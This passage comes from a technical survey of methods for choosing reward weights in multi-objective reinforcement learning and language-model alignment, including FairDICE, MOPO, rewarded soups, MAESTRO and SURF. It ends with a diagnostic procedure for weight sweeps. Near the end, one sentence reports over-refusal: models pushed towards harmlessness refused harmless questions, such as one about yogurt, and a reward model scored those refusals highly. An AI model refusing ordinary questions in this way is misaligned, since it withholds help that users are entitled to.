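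Park and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated junction where more cars arrived from the north and south than from the east and west. Each direction's reward was proportional to minus the total waiting time of its cars. The worst-off direction had a return of −1,455, compared with −2,397 under equal weights. On average, the learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When they switched off weight learning and kept everything else the same, the gap between the directions widened again.

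This comparison shows that equal weights are a poor setting for maximin at this junction. It isn't evidence against linear weights, because the better policy also maximizes a weighted sum with an entropy bonus. Park and colleagues also compared their method with one that maximizes the expected minimum of each run's returns. That method scored −1,837, but it was at a disadvantage because it was scored on the minimum of expected returns, which it wasn't trained to maximize.

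In a second test, an agent searched a maze for one item of one type and three of another. With Park and colleagues' method, it collected an average of 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, compared with 0.76 and 2.56 with equal weights. The agent can collect all four items, so the same policy is best for all positive weights. Equal weights must therefore have done worse because of how training went.

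### FairDICE

*FairDICE* learns the weights and the policy from a fixed dataset, so the system doesn't have to try anything out during training. The developer chooses a welfare function and the strength β of the penalty for departing from the dataset. The algorithm then learns one weight μ_i per person, along with a value for each state, as follows:

1. For each recorded action, add its rewards, weighted by μ_i, to the discounted value of the next state, and subtract the value of the current state. The result measures how much better the action is than expected.
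2. Convert this into a ratio, which states how much more or less often than the dataset the new policy should visit that state and take that action. A larger β keeps the ratios closer to 1.
3. Adjust the state values and the weights together to reduce a single loss.
4. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with each action counting in proportion to its ratio.

For Nash welfare, the slope of the loss with respect to μ_i is J_i − 1/μ_i, where J_i is person i's return under the current ratios. Step 3 therefore raises a weight below 1/J_i, the value given by the supporting-weight formula, and lowers one above it. The loss also contains minus the logarithm of each weight, which stops the weights from shrinking to zero, much as the condition on their geometric mean does in the identity above.

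The algorithm needs only one extra number per person. Kim, Lee and colleagues first tried it in a small maze with three goals, each with its own reward, using 300 recorded runs of an agent that moved at random. They measured equality with Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal and 1/n when one of n people gets everything. Maximizing the total return gave an index of 0.500, and maximizing Nash welfare gave 0.996. The total return fell only from 0.086 to 0.082.

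In another experiment, on randomly generated tasks, random noise was added to the weights that FairDICE had learned for Nash welfare, and new policies were trained with the resulting weights held fixed. Nash welfare was highest with no noise and fell as the noise increased. This is good evidence that the learned weights were the right ones for a linear objective with the same penalty.

They then compared FairDICE with weights found by search on simulated walking, running and swimming robots. The baselines were three networks that take the weights as an input and learn to imitate recorded behaviour. They tried 30 evenly spaced weight settings for each network on five tasks with two objectives, such as speed and energy use. On a sixth task with three objectives, they sampled 50 settings, about as dense as a grid with steps of 1/8. They report that FairDICE's Nash welfare was competitive with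 or better than the search's best result on the two-objective tasks, and that it also did well on the three-objective task.

The search makes this a fairer test of what the weights can reach than a comparison with equal weights. However, the baselines also use different learning methods from FairDICE, so a difference in welfare may not come from the weights. Training FairDICE at each of the fixed weight settings would separate the effect of the weights from that of the learning method. FairDICE needed some searching too, since Kim, Lee and colleagues tried five values of β.

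Good scores on these datasets are also weak evidence that the algorithm learned useful weights. The recorded policies were trained for preferences across the whole range, so the data already contained balanced behaviour. On the swimming robot, Nash welfare fell as FairDICE moved further from the data, and the baselines did well at all weights. The replication study discussed earlier found that a single wrong sign made the algorithm merely imitate its dataset. Such an error could easily go unnoticed on a task like this.

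### The projection method

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, look for weights for language models that developers train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgements of its responses. Their welfare function, for rewards averaged over responses, is

(a_1 J_1^p + ... + a_n J_n^p)^(1/p).

The importance weights a_i add up to 1 and represent how much each objective matters. They generally differ from the linear weights that reach the optimum, which are proportional to a_i J_i^(p−1).

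The developer sets a target c for welfare. All the reward vectors with welfare of at least c form a convex target set, and the method, called MOPO, tries to bring the model's average rewards as close to this set as possible. The practical version works as follows:

1. Train one model for each objective.
2. Combine the models with equal weights by logit mixing, which merges their next-token probabilities.
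3. Measure the combined model's average rewards on 100 samples.
4. Find the nearest point in the target set. The differences between its coordinates and the measured rewards, scaled to add up to 1, are the new weights.
5. Average these with the weights from earlier rounds, mix the models again and repeat. Xiong and Singh used seven rounds.

No training is needed after step 1, so changing p or the importance weights costs only a few more rounds of measurement.

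The theoretical version averages the reward vectors instead of the weights, and it returns a lottery over the policies from all rounds. On the flat front, with maximin and a target of 2.2, equal weights first select (1, 4). Only person 1 is below the target, so all the weight goes to person 1, and the next policy gives (3, 1). The average is now (2, 2.5), with person 1 still below the target, so the third policy also gives (3, 1). The average becomes (2.33, 2), which puts person 2 below the target, so the fourth policy gives (1, 4). The fifth gives (3, 1), and the average over the five rounds is exactly (2.2, 2.2).

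The method reaches the optimum here because the target, 2.2, is the best attainable minimum, which a developer wouldn't normally know. With a target of 3, the closest attainable point is about (2.08, 2.38), so the worst-off person gets 2.08 instead of 2.2. Xiong and Singh prove that, for maximin, the loss is at most (√n + 1) times the error in the target. A developer can look for the right target by raising it until the method no longer reaches it.

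Xiong and Singh used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in their main experiments. The table shows the distance from the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness at p = 0.5 (smaller is better). Rewarded soups averages the parameters of the separately trained models. Direct aggregation trains a model on the power mean of each response's rewards.

| Importance weights | Direct aggregation | Logit mixing | Rewarded soups | MOPO |
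|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.555 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.229 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.459 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.314 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.004 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.526 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 0.184 |

MOPO looks far better than the linear methods here, but the comparison doesn't test what linear weights can reach. Xiong and Singh list the baselines by importance weight and report no search for better weights. If they used the importance weights as linear weights, as the table suggests, the baselines were optimized for p = 1. The practical version of MOPO also produces all its policies by logit mixing at some linear weights, so a thorough search over logit mixing's weights would have done at least as well as MOPO, apart from measurement error. The table instead suggests how much a developer can lose by using the importance weights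 as linear weights.

The advantage was also much smaller for harmlessness and humour. With importance weights of 0.1 and 0.9, MOPO's distance was 0.335 and logit mixing's 0.337, and at 0.3 and 0.7 logit mixing was slightly better. Direct aggregation did badly on both pairs. Xiong and Singh suspect this is because they had to replace negative rewards with zero, which gives training nothing to improve on. Direct aggregation also averages welfare over responses, whereas the distances use the welfare of average rewards.

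For maximin, Xiong and Singh compared MOPO with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that trains directly for the worst-off objective. They claim that MOPO does better, but their figures support this for only one of the two pairs of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.034 with MOPO and −0.135 with MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, it was 1.097 with MOPO and 1.146 with MaxMin-RLHF.

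The same method can serve several groups with different welfare rules. If one group wants a high power mean at p = 0.5 and another wants a high minimum, the developer can aim for the reward vectors that satisfy both. On such problems, MOPO came closer to the target than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten cases.

### Reweighting groups during training

Other methods for language models adjust the weights on groups of people during training. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) learns a separate reward model for each group and aims for maximin over the groups' expected rewards. At each step, it updates the language model using the group that is doing worst, which amounts to giving that group all the weight until another falls behind it.

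*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) studies a setting where groups keep their data private. A server sends the model's responses to each group, and the group returns only scores. The groups are countries in an international opinion survey. For each question, the model's response is a single prediction of how a typical group would answer. Every country scores that same prediction by how close it is to the country's own answers, as estimated by a separate model.

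The server then has to combine the groups' scores into one reward. Srewa and colleagues compare the average, the minimum and the maximum with their own adaptive rule. Taking the minimum for each response maximizes the expected minimum score, whereas maximin over the groups' average scores maximizes the lowest average. As with the two response styles earlier, a model trained on the minimum may write compromises even when alternating between styles would give every group a higher average.

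The adaptive rule gives each group a weight based on its past scores:

v_g is proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1),

where h_g is group g's past score and the weights add up to 1. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The reward is the logarithm of the average of exp(v_g r_g), where r_g is the group's score for the current response. Chanwoo Park and colleagues had proposed a similar formula with one fixed parameter for all groups, which favours low-scoring groups when the parameter is negative. The adaptive version uses only positive weights, so the formula itself doesn't favour equality. With two equally weighted groups, scores of (0, 1) give a reward of 0.28, and scores of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.25.

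The concern for low-scoring groups therefore comes from the weights. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the reward is close to a weighted sum with weights that change during training. If training settles down, h_g becomes group g's average score J_g, and the weights are proportional to exp(−J_g/0.1). These are the supporting weights for a soft minimum,

−0.1 × log of the average of exp(−J_g/0.1),

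so the method approximately maximizes this function, which is neither maximin nor a power mean. Two groups with average scores of 0.8 and 0.9 have a soft minimum of about 0.84, between their minimum of 0.80 and their average of 0.85.

However, the rule switches to a plain average when the scores are similar enough across groups. Srewa and colleagues measure similarity with a fairness index, 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean, and they average the index over questions. The rule switches at an index of 0.9, where the standard deviation is about a third of the mean. When they scored predictions by cosine similarity, the index was already 0.97 before this training began. The adaptive rule would then have been a plain average from the start, which would explain why it and the plain average produced nearly identical results.

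The evidence that the adaptive rule protects the worst-off group is also mixed. Srewa and colleagues state that it gave the best worst-group results when the model ranked the answers and they scored the rankings with the Borda method, which gives more credit for getting the top positions right. But in their table, plain averaging has a better worst-group score than the adaptive rule, 0.47 compared with 0.45. The adaptive rule has the best average score, 0.61 compared with 0.58 for plain averaging.

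*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) refines the method by smoothing each group's past scores over several rounds and raising the switching point to 0.99. It also tests three small language models and adds a survey of demographic groups in the United States. On the international survey, when the models gave one distribution over the answers to each question, APPA had the highest average and the highest worst-group score for all three models. For Gemma 2, these were 0.861 and 0.843. APPA did not always lead on the US survey. With Qwen3, the smallest model, training on the minimum gave a higher average score than APPA when predicting distributions (0.823 compared with 0.780). With Llama 3.2, it gave a slightly better worst-group score when ranking answers (0.294 compared with 0.285).

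APPA usually beats training on the minimum at raising the lowest group's score. Srewa and colleagues argue that this is because the minimum discards information from all the other groups. Another reason may be that maximizing each response's minimum score is not the same as maximizing the lowest group average.

Even with the higher switching point, two groups that score 0.8 and 0.9 on every question have an index of about 0.997, so APPA would give them equal weight despite the gap. In the country experiments where APPA predicted distributions, its index ended above 0.999, so the last part of training maximized the plain average. A developer who wants something closer to maximin would have to remove the switch and replace the 0.1 in the weight formula with a smaller number. Small differences in past scores would then change the weights more, and the policy could start alternating between groups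 again.

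## Testing whether a trained policy follows its weights

The search methods above assume that the policy at each weight setting maximizes the weighted sum for that setting. Training a separate policy for every setting comes closest to this, but it takes a lot of compute, so developers of adjustable language models usually approximate it. Some average the parameters of a few specialist models, some mix the specialists' output probabilities, and others train one network that takes the weights as an input. If the result misses the welfare optimum, the deployer needs to know whether the linear weights or the approximation caused the error.

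### Averaging the parameters of specialists

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) starts from one pre-trained model and trains a copy of it on each reward. At deployment it uses a single network with parameters λ_1 θ_1 + ... + λ_n θ_n, where θ_i are the parameters of the copy trained on reward i and the coefficients λ_i add up to 1. Changing the coefficients requires no further training.

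Averaging the specialists' parameters relies on two hypotheses. The first is that the averaged network earns at least the average of the specialists' rewards, weighted in the same proportions, on every reward. If so, it is at least as good for everyone as a lottery that picks a specialist with those proportions as probabilities. The second is that the averaged networks cover the whole Pareto front. Both hypotheses depend on the shared starting point, which keeps the specialists' parameters close together. The first fails for networks trained from scratch.

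Averaging is exact if each reward equals some maximum minus the squared distance from its specialist's parameters, because the weighted sum is then highest at the weighted average of those parameters. But if one reward falls off faster than another, the best parameters lie closer to that reward's specialist. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

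r_1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r_2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their equal average is (2, 0). With equal weights, the best parameters are (2, −0.6).

| Policy | r_1 | r_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the specialists | −4 | −10 |
| Equal average of their parameters | −2 | −5 |
| Best policy at a weight of 0.5 on r_1 | −3.56 | −1.64 |
| Best policy at a weight of 0.7 on r_1 | −1.96 | −4.13 |

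The averaged network is much better than the coin toss, as the first hypothesis requires. The second hypothesis fails, because the best policy at a weight of 0.7 is better than the averaged network on both rewards.

The coefficients also aren't the same as linear weights. In this example, the maximin policy has a weight of about 0.61 on r_1, and the lower of its two rewards is −2.71. Averaging can raise the lower reward only to −3.00, with a coefficient of 0.39 on the first specialist. If a deployer used the supporting weight of 0.61 as the coefficient, the lower reward would be −7.44. Rame and colleagues avoid this mistake by trying many coefficients, measuring the rewards of each averaged network, and keeping the network that scores best on the user's own reward. A deployer could select by Nash welfare or the minimum reward instead.

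Xie and colleagues reduce the loss by training each specialist on a mixture of rewards. In the example, they train one model with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging the two models gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right. For other weights, they choose coefficients that make the weighted average of the models' training weights equal the weights the user requested. If the training weights are 0.7 and 0.3, a request for 0.9 requires coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, so the method extrapolates beyond both models. Bringing the training weights closer together also makes the models more alike, which leaves less difference to interpolate between. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) report in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the front collapsed at 0.6, the value Xie and colleagues had recommended.

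Measurements of the gap between averaged and directly trained models differ. Rame and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize text and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. For news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and direct training at several weights scored 0.340. For Reddit posts, averaging was marginally better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Jiang and colleagues also used Reddit posts, but they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured hypervolume, the area that a front dominates, so larger is better. Averaging scored 0.75, while policies trained directly at evenly spaced weights scored 3.76. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model and short training may explain this gap. The reward models and training settings may also have differed between the two studies, so a developer cannot use either result to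 predict how well averaging will work on another model.

### Mixing the specialists' probabilities

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) presents multi-objective decoding, which keeps the specialists separate and combines their output probabilities. With KL regularization, there is a sense in which this is exact. If specialist i maximizes reward r_i minus a penalty of strength β, it gives response y the probability

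π_i(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r_i(y)/β).

Now raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

π_1(y)^(w_1) × ... × π_n(y)^(w_n) is proportional to π_ref(y)^(w_1 + ... + w_n) × exp((w_1 r_1(y) + ... + w_n r_n(y))/β).

The weights add up to 1, so the first factor is π_ref(y), and the product becomes the formula for the policy that maximizes the weighted sum minus the penalty. In the earlier example with response styles that score (9, 1) and (1, 9), each specialist uses its own style 88% of the time when β = 4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the product uses the first style 60% of the time, as direct training would.

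This product is a weighted geometric mean of probabilities, which makes it look like Nash welfare, but it combines the rewards linearly. If the developer wants to apply a power mean to each response's rewards, the best policy is instead proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(M_p(r_1(y), ..., r_n(y))/β).

For p below 1, M_p is not a weighted sum, so the specialists' product can't generally match this policy. Suppose a third style scores (4, 4), the reference policy uses all three styles equally often, and β = 1. The best policy for Nash welfare uses the third style 58% of the time, while the product uses it at most 16% of the time, whatever the weights.

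When the power mean applies to expected rewards, the product can still produce the optimum if the developer knows the multipliers μ_i and uses them as exponents. If the multipliers sum to S instead of 1, the product also needs a factor of π_ref(y)^(1−S) to keep the penalty at the right strength.

Language models generate one token at a time, whereas the formula applies to whole responses. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* acknowledges that mixing token by token may degrade performance. For example, suppose two specialists each choose between the same two opening tokens with equal probability. After one opening, the first specialist takes Ana's side 99% of the time and the second takes Ben's side 99% of the time. After the other opening, both write the same compromise. With equal weights, the exact mixture of whole responses produces the compromise 83% of the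 time. Mixing token by token produces it only 50% of the time, because the specialists' probabilities for the opening token don't reflect their later disagreement.

The derivation also assumes that each specialist is exactly optimal. If specialists are imperfect, their errors carry over into the mixture, even at weights where a directly trained policy would do well. Running the mixture requires every specialist to process every token.

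### Training one network for all weights

*Panacea* (2024) was an early attempt to make one language model work for every weight setting. It inserts the weights into small sets of parameters added to the network's layers and trains on weights drawn at random. In experiments with up to ten objectives, it produced convex, evenly distributed fronts.

Such a network is usually trained to maximise its weighted return, averaged over the weights drawn in training. Lee and colleagues prove that this average can be higher for a network that does badly at some weight settings. Suppose 10% of the training weights are hard to do well on. One network gets a weighted return of 6 on the easy settings and 4 on the hard ones, for an average of 5.8. Another gets 7 and 3, for an average of 6.6. Training on the average selects the second network, although it does worse on the hard settings. If the weights that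 support the maximin or Nash optimum are among the hard 10%, a deployer who sets them correctly will still get a poor policy.

This wouldn't happen if one network could learn the best policy for every setting, because that network would also have the highest average. The problem therefore comes from limited networks and training, not from the shape of the attainable set.

Drawing different weights can help, but Lee and colleagues found no fixed distribution that worked everywhere. Concentrating on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it made the front collapse, and concentrating on extreme weights restored it. Their own method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training:

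1. Draw weights at random and write them into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Collect the model's responses.
2. Score each response by its weighted reward, and shift the distribution towards weights with low scores.
3. Draw new weights from the shifted distribution, train the model on the corresponding weighted rewards, and repeat.

Step 2 is connected to maximin. If the network were perfect, its weighted return at weights w would be L(w), the largest attainable weighted sum. On a convex attainable set, L is lowest at the weights that support the maximin optimum, so the method would concentrate training on the weights that a maximin deployer needs. In practice the connection is weaker, because step 2 uses each reward's approximate rank within a small batch instead of the reward itself, and the distribution never shrinks to a single point.

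Even a well-trained network can have low returns at some weights. On the earlier curved front, a perfect network has a weighted return of 3 when all the weight is on person 2, but only 0.95 at the maximin weights. A network that gets 1.5 at a weight of 0.2 on person 1, where 2.4 is possible, would have much more room to improve there than at the maximin weights. But a method that trains more where returns are low would still favor the maximin weights. A deployer who wants Nash welfare therefore has less reason than one who wants maximin to expect the extra training at the weights they need.

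Lee and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows hypervolume and the lowest weighted return among the settings they tried, and higher is better for both. "Rewards-in-Context" is an earlier method that writes target reward values into the prompt.

| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Harmless–helpful: lowest weighted return | Summaries: hypervolume | Summaries: lowest weighted return |
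|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

MAESTRO was clearly ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness, and also on humour and helpfulness, but its lead on summaries was within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea, so their results don't show whether the original method works as well as *Panacea* claims. They also ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step. None of these figures is a welfare score. With equal weights, a return of 0.76 could come from two rewards of 0.76 or from rewards of 2 and −0.48.

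Lee and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each of eleven weight settings. They report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded these policies on the assistant tasks, using 9 GPU hours instead of 102. This is encouraging for a single adjustable network, but it also suggests that the separate policies were not fully optimal, because no shared network can beat the best policy for a given weight setting under the same training objective.

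### When training doesn't reach the weighted optimum

Even a policy trained for a single weight setting can miss its optimum. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to write film reviews that were both positive in tone and of the desired length. Their method did better on both rewards than training on a fixed weighted sum. They attribute the difference to the limitations of fixed weights. But a policy that is worse on both rewards can't maximize any weighted sum of them, so the weighted-sum training must have missed its own optimum. Their method also uses a modified learning algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.

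Conflicting gradients are one possible reason for such failures. Suppose Ana's return rises fastest when the parameters move in the direction (1, 0), and Ben's in the direction (−2, 1). With equal weights, training moves the parameters in the direction (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers Ana's return. Moving them in the direction (1, 3) would raise both returns.

Some algorithms correct the direction of each step to avoid this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, warn that the correction can go too far towards an objective the user gave little weight, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight. They prove that wherever training settles, no small change to the parameters improves the weighted objective to first order. This property is useful for adjustable weights, because without it a correction could replace the deployer's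 weights with others unnoticed. It doesn't guarantee the best policy for those weights, since in the two-step task earlier the weighted sum was at its lowest at one such point.

### Why equal steps of the dial aren't equal steps along the front

A perfectly trained system can still seem to respond badly to its weights. With the (9, 1) and (1, 9) styles and β = 1, the best policy uses the first style 4% of the time at a weight of 0.3, 17% at 0.4 and 50% at 0.5. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 barely changes the policy, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 covers two-thirds of the front.

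Jiang and colleagues describe this with a *traversal speed*. Let F(w) be the pair of returns under the best policy at weight w, with the KL penalty subtracted from each. The speed v(w) is the length of F's derivative with respect to w, that is, how far the returns move per unit of weight. When the task has one state, such as a single prompt, the speed is

v(w) = (1/β) × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × the variance of r_1 − r_2,

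where the variance is over responses drawn from the best policy at w. The square root only varies between about 0.71 and 1, so the variance does most of the work. The dial moves the returns quickly when the model mixes responses that favour different people, and slowly once nearly all its responses favour the same person. In the example, the speed is about 45 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.4 at 0.9.

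Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the distance travelled along the front, s(w). Dividing by the total length gives

Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1),

the fraction of the front covered at weight w. To place N + 1 policies at equal distances along the front, Jiang and colleagues use the weights

w_k = Φ⁻¹(k/N), for k = 0, 1, ..., N.

If we measure distance by rewards alone in the two-style example, this rule gives weights of about 0.36, 0.43 and 0.50 for the points 10%, 25% and 50% of the way along the front. A developer could build the correction into the dial, so that setting it to 25% would put the returns a quarter of the way along the front.

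Usually the developer doesn't know Φ in advance. Jiang and colleagues' method, SURF, starts with evenly spaced weights and partly trains the policies. It then uses the distances between the policies' returns to estimate Φ, and adjusts the weights. Training continues from the existing policies, so each round takes less computation than starting again. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for two objectives and a smooth front, the error in the estimate of Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N².

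The SURF experiment on the Reddit summaries used one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. Each policy received the same amount of training, whether its weights came from SURF or were evenly spaced.

| Measure | Parameter averaging | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.75 | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Variation in gaps, relative to their mean | 1.69 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
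| Largest gap divided by smallest | 161 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The improvement in spacing is better supported than the improvement in hypervolume, which is smaller than the standard deviation between evaluation batches. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.35 for SURF. These standard deviations are across batches of 64 prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would change if Jiang and colleagues retrained the models.

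A method can space its points evenly and still produce poor policies. In a simulated treasure hunt, parameter averaging had the most even spacing of all the methods, but its policies were not on the Pareto front. Even spacing also doesn't place a policy at the welfare optimum. The distance between points depends on the units of the rewards, so multiplying one person's rewards by ten would move most of the points to where that person's return changes fastest.

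For a deployer who wants one welfare optimum, SURF is most useful for showing where to try more closely spaced weights. In the two-style example, maximin gives each group 5 at a weight of 0.50. If a sweep tried 0.45 and 0.55 but nothing in between, its best minimum would be only 3.5. No spacing rule can solve the problem when the front is flat and there is no penalty.

### A test procedure

A developer can tell most of these problems apart with one sweep of the weights and a few extra training runs. The procedure applies to welfare computed from expected returns.

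1. Score the starting model's responses to a set of prompts with every reward model, and check how often the reward models rank pairs of responses in the same order. Lee and colleagues found 26% agreement for harmlessness and helpfulness, which means a strong conflict, and about 44% for summary quality and faithfulness, which is close to chance.
2. Set the dial to about eleven evenly spaced weights. At each one, measure everyone's average return on the same new prompts, and the KL divergence from the reference policy if training penalized it.
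3. Plot each person's return against the weight, then plot the returns against each other to show the front. Calculate Nash welfare, the minimum and any other power mean of interest at every setting, and add weights wherever the returns move quickly.
4. Check that each setting's policy has the highest weighted sum at its own weights, compared with the policies from all the other settings.
5. Train a separate policy at one or two of the weights, and another directly for maximin or Nash welfare. Use the same penalty and a similar training budget, and compare their returns and welfare with the best the dial achieved.

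Step 4 requires nothing extra, and it works whether or not the attainable set is convex. Suppose a conditioned network on the curved front returns (0.60, 1.85) at a weight of 0.75 on person 1, and (0.95, 0.95) at 0.90. At 0.75, the first policy scores 0.91 and the second scores 0.95, so the network has learned a better policy for that weight but doesn't use it there. If the difference is larger than the measurement error, this is a training failure.

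When training includes a KL penalty, the developer has to subtract it from each person's return before comparing settings. Otherwise, a policy may look worse than another only because it stayed closer to the reference.

For language models, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a maximin comparison for step 5 without changing the underlying model. The method recalculates the worst-case weights for each block of text as the model generates it. In tests with up to ten values, its worst reward was consistently higher than with equal-weight decoding, although both methods did worse as the number of values grew. However, it is designed to raise the worst objective within each response, rather than the lowest average over all prompts.

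The table shows how to read the four most common symptoms.

| Symptom | Possible geometric cause | Possible training cause |
|---|---|---|
| The returns jump between neighbouring weights | A flat face, a dent or a fast stretch of the front | The network has learned only a few distinct behaviours |
| Many weights give almost the same returns | One policy is best over a wide range, or the rewards barely conflict | The network ignores its weights |
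| One setting is worse for everyone than another | None, if every weight is positive and the returns include the penalty | Undertraining, or a poor way of combining specialists |
| No setting gives returns in the middle of the front | A flat face or a dent | The network is undertrained at balanced weights |

If the returns jump between two weight settings, the developer can try weights in between. If the returns then change gradually over a small range, the policy is following its weights, but the developer needs to use smaller steps there. If they still jump, the Pareto front may be flat or curve inward at that point.

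When a policy's returns cluster across different weights, training a separate policy at one of those weights usually shows whether the network is at fault. If the separate policy has a clearly higher weighted sum than the adjustable policy at that weight, the network isn't using its weights properly. A network that ignores its weights completely can do no better than maximize the return at the average of its training weights, so its returns will cluster near those of a policy trained at that average. Lee and colleagues saw clustering that wasn't caused by the network misusing its weights when they paired two reward models that ranked responses almost independently. MAESTRO produced nearly the same responses at every setting, but separately trained policies also spread out only slightly.

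A gap in the middle matters most for welfare, because maximin and Nash welfare often favour balanced returns. The policy trained directly for welfare in step 5 can show what caused it. Suppose the scheduler's dial produces only (1, 4) and (2, 2), which tie at a weight of 2/3 on Ana, where both score 2. The developer should calculate the direct policy's weighted sum at that weight:

- If the direct policy returns (1.6, 3.1), it scores 2.1. It beats both of the dial's policies, so the dial should have found it or something better, and more training may help.
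- If it returns (1.5, 3), it scores 2. The front between the dial's policies appears to be flat, so the developer needs a mixture or a penalty to select this point.
- If it returns (1.4, 3.1), it scores 1.97. This is policy D from earlier, which no linear weights select.

The direct policy may also be undertrained, so if its welfare is lower than the best achieved by adjusting the weights, the developer can't conclude that a better-trained direct policy would also fall short.

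The reward models can also make the test misleading. When Lee and colleagues rescored responses with reward models not used in training, the front from Rewards-in-Context collapsed, while MAESTRO stayed ahead. They also found that, at settings that strongly favoured harmlessness, models trained on one dataset refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals high scores and the new one penalized them, so a sweep scored only with the original would have missed the problem.

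## Setting the welfare rule directly instead of the weights

To get maximin or Nash welfare from linear weights, a deployer has to work out which weights produce it, and do so again whenever the front moves. Other controls let the deployer set something closer to the welfare rule, such as how much priority the worst-off person gets, or the exponent p itself. Most of these controls still require some translation between the rule and the setting.

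### Weighted maximin

Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, a weighted version of maximin. Let z_i be the highest return that any policy can give person i, plus a tiny constant. The system minimizes

the maximum over i of λ_i (z_i − J_i),

where the weights λ_i are positive and add up to 1. The difference z_i − J_i is person i's shortfall from their own best outcome, so the system makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible.

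In the scheduler, Ana can get at most 2 jobs a day and Ben at most 4. Policy D returns (1.4, 3.1), so its shortfalls are 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.6 on Ana, the system picks D because it has the lowest score, 0.36, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. Any weight on Ana between about 0.47 and 0.77 also selects D. Without randomization, D is the best policy under Nash welfare, but no linear weights select it.

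This works because any return vector J on the Pareto front has equal weighted shortfalls when each λ_i is proportional to 1/(z_i − J_i). Another vector can then score better only by giving everyone more than J does, and no attainable vector does that. The argument doesn't use convexity, so it also holds for non-convex fronts.

Flat faces are also less of a problem for Tchebycheff scalarization. In the earlier example with actions that return (1, 4) and (3, 1), the same linear weight of 0.6 on person 1 supports both the maximin and the Nash optimum. Tchebycheff scalarization selects them with different weights on person 1, about 0.69 for maximin and about 0.52 for Nash.

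However, the 0.52 comes from the shortfalls at the Nash optimum, so the deployer has to find that optimum first. Setting p = 0 doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights give (1.8, 2.8), which equalizes the shortfalls but is neither the maximin nor the Nash outcome. The weights also depend on the task. If person 2's returns halve, the best policy under Nash welfare stays the same, but the weight that selects it falls from 0.52 to 0.35.

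Maximin is an exception. If the developer uses the same large number for every z_i, equal weights always produce the maximin policy, even after the front changes.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the solutions over all positive weights are exactly the weakly Pareto optimal policies, with or without randomization. A solution that isn't unique may be dominated. To address this, they propose a smoothed version that replaces the maximum with a soft maximum and better separates Pareto optimal policies from those that are only weakly optimal.

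Their training algorithm returns a random mixture of policies, and they leave an efficient method for deterministic policies as an open question. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they also give a method that explores once, before anyone has chosen λ. The developer can then compute a policy for any λ from the stored data.

### Networks that take Gini weights

Siddique and colleagues keep the design of Envelope Q-learning, in which one network takes the weights as an input, but replace the linear weights with Gini weights, which always give the largest weight to whoever is worst off. During training, the algorithm draws many weight vectors. For each one, it adds each action's immediate reward to the estimated future returns and picks the action whose total has the highest Gini welfare. A second version includes the rewards accrued so far in the state, and a third also samples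 actions from a learned distribution. The deployer can change the Gini weights without retraining.

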